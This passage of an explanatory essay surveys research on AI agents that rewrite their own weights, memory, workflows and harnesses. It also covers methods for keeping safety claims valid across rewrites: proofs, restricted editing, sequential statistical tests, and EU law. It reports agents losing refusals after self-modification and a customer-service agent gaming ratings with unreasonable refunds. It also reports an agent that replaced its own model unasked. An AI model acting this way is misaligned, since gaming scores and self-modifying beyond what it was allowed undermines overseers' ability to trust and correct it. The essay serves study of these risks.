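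The smaller models in the family did badly, although each had only one session on its own weights. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit. The 4-billion-weight model added random noise to its weights, kept adding more after its tests showed that it could no longer solve anything, and withdrew all its edits at the end. The 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that cut its score from 47.5% to zero. It had tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not have revealed a loss.

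In a second experiment, the researchers copied the largest model and replaced eight rows of one matrix in the copy with noise, after which the copy solved nothing. The undamaged model, told only that some values were corrupt, found the matrix because its largest weight was 1,397 times the typical size. It capped the extreme values there and in 19 healthy matrices. The copy recovered to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the original. Capping only the damaged matrix would have brought it to 55%, so the unnecessary changes caused most of the remaining loss. Because a healthy model did the diagnosis, the experiment doesn't show whether a damaged model could repair itself, although Fan and colleagues compare the result to a robot that fixes itself.

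### What happens to safety

All of these experiments rewarded systems for solving tasks. Shao and colleagues asked what happens meanwhile to behaviour that the task score leaves out, such as refusing to write harmful code. Two of their experiments measured the same refusals before and after an agent changed itself, and again after the researchers had added a short warning to its instructions:

| What the agent changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | With a warning added |
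|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

In the memory experiment, a coding agent spent three rounds on ordinary software repairs and wrote down strategies that had worked. None of this work involved harmful requests, and the agent's weights stayed the same. The agent received a warning to treat its memories as references and decide for itself.

The workflow experiment is easier to explain. The system had optimised its workflow for coding tasks and ended up making three attempts at each task and selecting the best. The selection step tended to pick detailed solutions over cautious ones. If it picks any real answer over a refusal, the agent refuses only when all three attempts do. If each attempt independently refuses 36.3% of the time, that happens 0.363³ = 4.8% of the time, close to the 5.6% the researchers measured. Attempts at the same request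 are probably not independent, so the match may be partly luck. But the experiment shows how a sensible improvement can remove most of a safeguard without changing the model. The Darwin Gödel Machine also developed the method of making several attempts and choosing among them.

Changes to weights had similar effects. Safety scores fell gradually over 200 training steps in models that trained themselves on tasks they had invented, even when the tasks were harmless. A computer-using agent avoided phishing sites before it trained itself but clicked on them afterwards. Extra safety training raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

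Agents also wrote themselves unsafe tools. Shao and colleagues gave eight models a harmless task that invited them to write a tool, and then a similar task in which careless use of that tool would be dangerous. On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases. This figure measures how often stored tools lead to unsafe actions, not whether the agents had become worse.

These declines don't contradict Everitt and colleagues' theorem about realistic agents. Such an agent would consider refusals when judging a new workflow if it had cared about them at the start. The systems here kept whatever raised a score, and refusals weren't part of the score.

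Developers may not get to decide whether a system rewrites itself. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (Irregular, September 2026) describes a coding agent that replaced its own underlying model although nobody had asked it to.

### Gaming the measure

A system that improves itself against a score may raise the score in ways that defeat the score's purpose, as the dirt-dumping vacuum cleaner did. Shao and colleagues observed this in a simulated customer-service agent that remembered its past cases and the ratings customers had given. The agent behaved well for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund request, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. By round 60, its behaviour on the test questions had collapsed. A single highly rated refund was enough to cause this decline, whereas models that trained themselves got worse gradually.

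The researchers also wrote 40 cases in which an agent's memory linked a shortcut to good feedback. In one, a medical agent had received good feedback for reassuring patients, so it told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Leading models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, generally followed the shortcut in more than 60% of cases, but never did anything unsafe without the memories. Because the researchers designed these memories to mislead, the figure measures how easily the models can be misled and is only weak evidence of how often it would happen in use.

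The same danger exists for systems that edit their code. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, their loop could make the problem worse from one generation to the next, although they found no harmful behaviour in the agents they produced. In the hyperagent experiments, the agents never saw the final test tasks, so they could not learn the answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this did not stop the agents from gaming the scores they trained on.

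### Did the systems become more rational?

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, September 2026), a survey that is also not yet peer reviewed, gives a fair summary of the capability results. It concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. Existing studies do not establish that self-improvement is unrestricted or that it reliably speeds up. According to the survey, the main constraints are the quality of feedback, interactions between updates and the need for independent checks.

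The experiments measured task scores and safety, not the consistency of the systems' preferences, so they don't show whether the systems became more coherent. A robot could deliver more parcels after a rewrite and still have acquired a cycle in its preferences that no delivery exposed. Even the successful weight edit had mixed effects, with 439 of 3,920 answers right only with the edit and 182 right only without it.

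Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving a model the preference questionnaire of Mazeika and colleagues, or the gambles of Mikaelson and colleagues, before and after it rewrites itself. The likely result is unclear. Hägele and colleagues observed that when models reason for longer, a larger share of their error is random, so an edit that makes a model stop sooner might make it more consistent. But the most consistent models in the gambling tests were probably consistent because they calculated the average payoff, and an edit that cut this calculation short could make them less so.

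## What can still be claimed about an agent after it has rewritten itself?

Suppose developers watch a delivery robot make 10,000 trips past building sites without entering one, and the robot then installs a new route planner. Those trips are evidence about the old program, but a different program will be driving tomorrow. A mathematical proof has the same limit because it applies to particular code. Wang and colleagues point out that a safety certificate for how an agent acts now doesn't cover the learner that will produce its later behaviour.

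The old evidence may still support the claim. If the robot stayed out because a separate controller cuts the motor at the fence, and the rewrite didn't change that controller, the earlier trips still count as evidence. They no longer do if it was the old planner that kept the robot out. The developers therefore need to know which part of the program produced the behaviour and whether the rewrite changed it. This is often hard to determine when the program is a neural network.

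### Three ways to carry a claim across

- Prove that every permitted rewrite preserves the property. If the first program has the property and no permitted rewrite can remove it, every later version has it too. The theorem about realistic agents has this form, as does the capacity condition under which Wang and colleagues show that an agent can still learn reliably.
- Test each new version. This requires no theory of what rewrites can do, but developers pay for it every time, and any test can be wrong.
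- Restrict what the agent may rewrite, so that the part responsible for the property stays as it was.

Recent systems rely heavily on restricting what the agent can edit. The system in *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) may edit only listed components, which can exclude useful changes, according to the paper. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes an agent that edits its harness, meaning the code, prompts and tools around its language model. The agent can't modify any of the safeguards, which include isolated test environments and a scan for cheating.

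A restriction works only if the rest of the program can't bypass it. Suppose the controller at the fence gets the robot's position from software the robot can edit. A rewrite that shifts every position by ten metres could then send the robot into the site while the controller works as designed.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

A theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice proved in 1953 implies that no checker can take any proposed rewrite and always determine correctly, in finite time, whether it is safe. The theorem covers any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their code looks, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it.

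The proof uses Turing's result that no general method can determine whether a program will finish. Suppose the property is "never enters a building site". For any program P, we can write a robot program that runs P while parked and, if P finishes, drives into the nearest site. The robot stays out of building sites only if P runs for ever. A checker that was right about every robot program could therefore be used to determine whether any program P finishes, which is impossible.

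Developers can still verify some programs. The theorem rules out a checker that is right about all programs, but a checker may also return "don't know". If developers rejected every rewrite that got this result, they would lose some good rewrites without accepting bad ones.

How many good rewrites developers lose depends on how the code is written. If every motor command passes through twenty lines of code that stop the robot at the edge of a mapped site, the checker only has to confirm that these lines are intact and that no other code can reach the motor. It can ignore the planner, however complicated. Developers can also require the agent to supply a proof with each rewrite, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this as long as the developers vouch for the checker.

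### How test errors accumulate

Errors build up over rewrites just as they do over the steps of a long task. If each rewrite keeps the property with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the probability that all 100 rewrites keep it is 0.37. To raise that to 0.95, each rewrite must keep the property with probability 0.95^(1/100), a failure rate of about 0.05%.

Errors are rarely independent, though. If they all come from one flaw in the test, such as a test street with no building site, the failures may all occur together, and the chance of getting through 100 rewrites could be as high as 99%, compared with as low as zero if the failures never coincide. The stricter target works whether or not the errors are independent, because the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate chances. At 0.05% each, 100 rewrites have at most a 5% chance of a failure.

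But these must be the failure rates of each rewrite when added to everything already installed, and testing the rewrite alone doesn't measure that. In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for updates to an agent's memory, instructions, skills and tools that are safe separately but unsafe together. They kept only pairs in which the original agent was safe and each update was safe and useful by itself. On a banking benchmark, 22 of 157 such pairs were unsafe together, as were 19 of 1,243 on a much broader benchmark. Another 18 failures appeared only when three updates were active at once.

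In the paper's example, one update adds Bob to a group that is allowed to use the company's bank accounts, and another adds an account. Bob can use the new account only after both updates. Testing every combination of updates soon becomes impractical. With 20 updates in each of three components, there are 9,200 ways to combine updates from two or three of them. The researchers instead check combinations while the agent runs, just before an action uses them.

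Small losses can also build up. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) let agents write rules for themselves and tested each rule before keeping it. Where they could replay old cases, they rejected 383 rules, of which 211 had fixed the original problem but broken something else. In one of five set-ups they tracked over time, the agent went from 1.7 points ahead of an unmodified copy to 1.6 points behind as its rules grew from 13 to 70, though every rule had passed. This may be chance, since at least one of five set-ups would show so strong a trend by luck about 10% of the time. But the periodic test of all the rules together could easily have missed such a decline, because it looked for large drops on particular cases.

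### Can later rewrites repair earlier ones?

The figure of 0.37 is the chance that the robot never loses the property. Developers may care more about whether it has the property now, and a later rewrite can restore what an earlier one broke. Suppose again that each rewrite has a 1% chance of breaking the property, but also some chance of repairing it if it is already broken:

| Chance that a rewrite repairs a broken property | Chance that the property holds after 100 rewrites |
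|---|---|
| 0% | 37% |
| 1% | 57% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 98% |

Even a modest rate of repair makes a large difference to something like delivery speed. It helps less when a single lapse is enough to cause a disaster, such as a robot ending up in a trench, because the repair comes too late to prevent it.

The table also assumes that the chance of repair stays the same after the property breaks. But Wang and colleagues warn that a rewrite can make an agent harder to correct. After long training, even ordinary neural networks can lose their ability to learn from new data.

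### Tests that allow for repeated attempts

An agent that tries many rewrites will find some that pass its tests by luck. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, studied small language models that edited their own instructions and kept any edit that raised their score on 40 test problems. When no real improvement was available, the models still accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72–100% of these did not help on 120 fresh problems. The smallest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy, while the largest lost none, so its unhelpful edits only wasted effort. These figures come from only three runs per model.

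PACE replaces this rule with a betting game. It runs the old and new programs on the same problems and ignores any problem that both solve or both fail. It starts with a stake of 1 and, on each remaining problem, bets half the stake that the new program solved it. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. PACE accepts the rewrite if the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6) or a longer mixed sequence.

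If the new program is no better, wins are no more likely than losses, so the average stake can't rise above 1. The stake therefore can't reach 20 more than one time in twenty, because if it did and PACE stopped betting each time, those cases alone would bring the average above 1. So a useless rewrite has at most a 5% chance of passing, even if developers check the result after every problem and stop whenever they like. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid. An ordinary significance test loses its guarantee if people keep checking it and stop at the first good result.

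The 5% applies to each rewrite, so an agent that tries 100 useless ones may still accept about five. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits the risk over the whole run by giving all the tests a shared error budget. With a budget of 5%, test *k* may use 5%/(*k*(*k* + 1)), which is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third. Since 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) = 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1), these amounts never add up to more than 5%. The agent therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever accepting a rewrite that isn't an improvement, even if the tests aren't independent. An agent that keeps rewriting itself is certain to make a mistake eventually if its error rate stays fixed and its errors are independent, but not if the rate falls fast enough.

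The price is that later rewrites need more evidence. The table applies PACE's betting rule to both approaches:

| Test | Error allowed | Wins in a row needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any test in PACE | 5% | 8 |
| 1st test with a shared budget | 2.5% | 10 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 19 |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 31 |

Stricter error levels make small improvements especially likely to be rejected. In one of Wu and colleagues' calculations, a modest improvement had a 29% chance of passing at an error level of 5%, but less than a 5% chance at the level allowed for the tenth test. They also prove that if the evidence from any one test is limited in strength, an agent with such a budget will accept only finitely many rewrites.

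The experiments don't show that the shared budget's benefits outweigh this drawback. In 2,000 simulated runs, a rule that accepted rewrites after a quick look at eight problems made at least one bad change in 76.5% of runs. The shared budget made none but needed about nine times as many evaluations. A plain 5% test of each rewrite also made none and needed slightly fewer evaluations than the shared budget.

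Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, accept a weaker guarantee so that more good rewrites pass. They limit the expected share of accepted rewrites that do unacceptable harm. With a limit of 5%, about five of every 100 accepted rewrites could be this harmful. In their experiments, an average of 2.78% of accepted rewrites made the agent worse, compared with 45.59% when every rewrite that raised the score was kept. The guarantee depends on an assumption about how far reusing test problems can inflate the results. Because it allows some harmful rewrites, it suits a score that can recover from them, but it can't support a claim such as "the robot never enters a building site".

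Wu and colleagues' method also lets developers allow a small loss from each rewrite. If they allow half a point, 20 acceptable rewrites could add up to a loss of ten points. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research on medical software in which this gradual decline is called bio-creep.

Measurement error also limits how good an agent can provably become. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a test that allows a rewrite to change results slightly on tasks the agent already does well, and counts the whole allowance as a possible loss. Suppose the agent fails 5% of its tasks, the allowance is 3 points and measurement errors total 2 points. The test can't confirm further improvement once the agent scores 1 − 0.95 × 0.03 − 0.02, or about 95%. A test that measures the actual losses can confirm improvements beyond that score, but near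 a perfect score the remaining gains are small and may take more and more evaluation to detect.

Like the earlier acceptance tests, these work only if the agent can't alter them and the test problems resemble its future work. A rewrite can change that work. For example, a robot that becomes faster may get longer routes. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) adds a correction for such shifts but says that the combined method has no proof of safety.

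### How much does past behaviour reveal?

Developers might instead assume that the agent is rational and predict its actions from its goal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out which actions observers can rule out in this way when conditions change. In their basic case, the agent maximises expected utility, observers can see how much utility each action produces, and the agent's beliefs about its actions are correct in the conditions where observers saw it act.

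Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. In the observed data, 40% of patients have blood pressure in a certain range. Among these patients, A helps everyone and B helps half. Doctors then give all patients a second drug that brings their blood pressure into that range. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond to A or B in this condition, so the observers don't know what the AI believes about them:

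| What the AI may believe about the other 60% | Patients helped by A | Patients helped by B | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A helps all of them and B none | 100% | 20% | A |
| B helps all of them and A none | 40% | 80% | B |

Both beliefs fit everything the AI has done, so perfect rationality doesn't determine its choice. If 90% of patients had been in the range from the start, A would help at least 90% of them and B at most 45% + 10% = 55%, so the observers could rule out B. In general, they can rule out an action only if some alternative's worst case is better than the action's best case. With these response rates, that requires more than two-thirds of patients to have been in the range already.

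Bellot and colleagues also prove that if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what, observers cannot use its past behaviour to rule out any action. Predictions are weaker for an agent that is only approximately rational, because observers can rule out an action only if an alternative is better by more than the agent might overlook. If the agent may have learned a different goal that was only correlated with the intended one in training, observers must also assume something about how closely the two are linked.

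These results apply when the agent stays the same and its surroundings change, so they don't cover a rewrite, which changes the agent itself. For a perfectly rational agent of the realistic type, Everitt and colleagues' theorem covers this case, so observers can still rule out whatever they could before. For a real agent, someone has to show that the successor kept the goal, and they can't do that from the old program's record.

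### Changes after sale in EU law

The same problem arises under the European Union's AI Act, because providers of high-risk systems must show that a system meets the law's requirements before they sell it. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, the provider can describe the expected changes in advance, and changes within that description don't count as substantial. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The assessment covers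 requirements such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight, but not rationality, so a recruitment system that prefers Alice to Bob, Bob to Carol and Carol to Alice could still pass.
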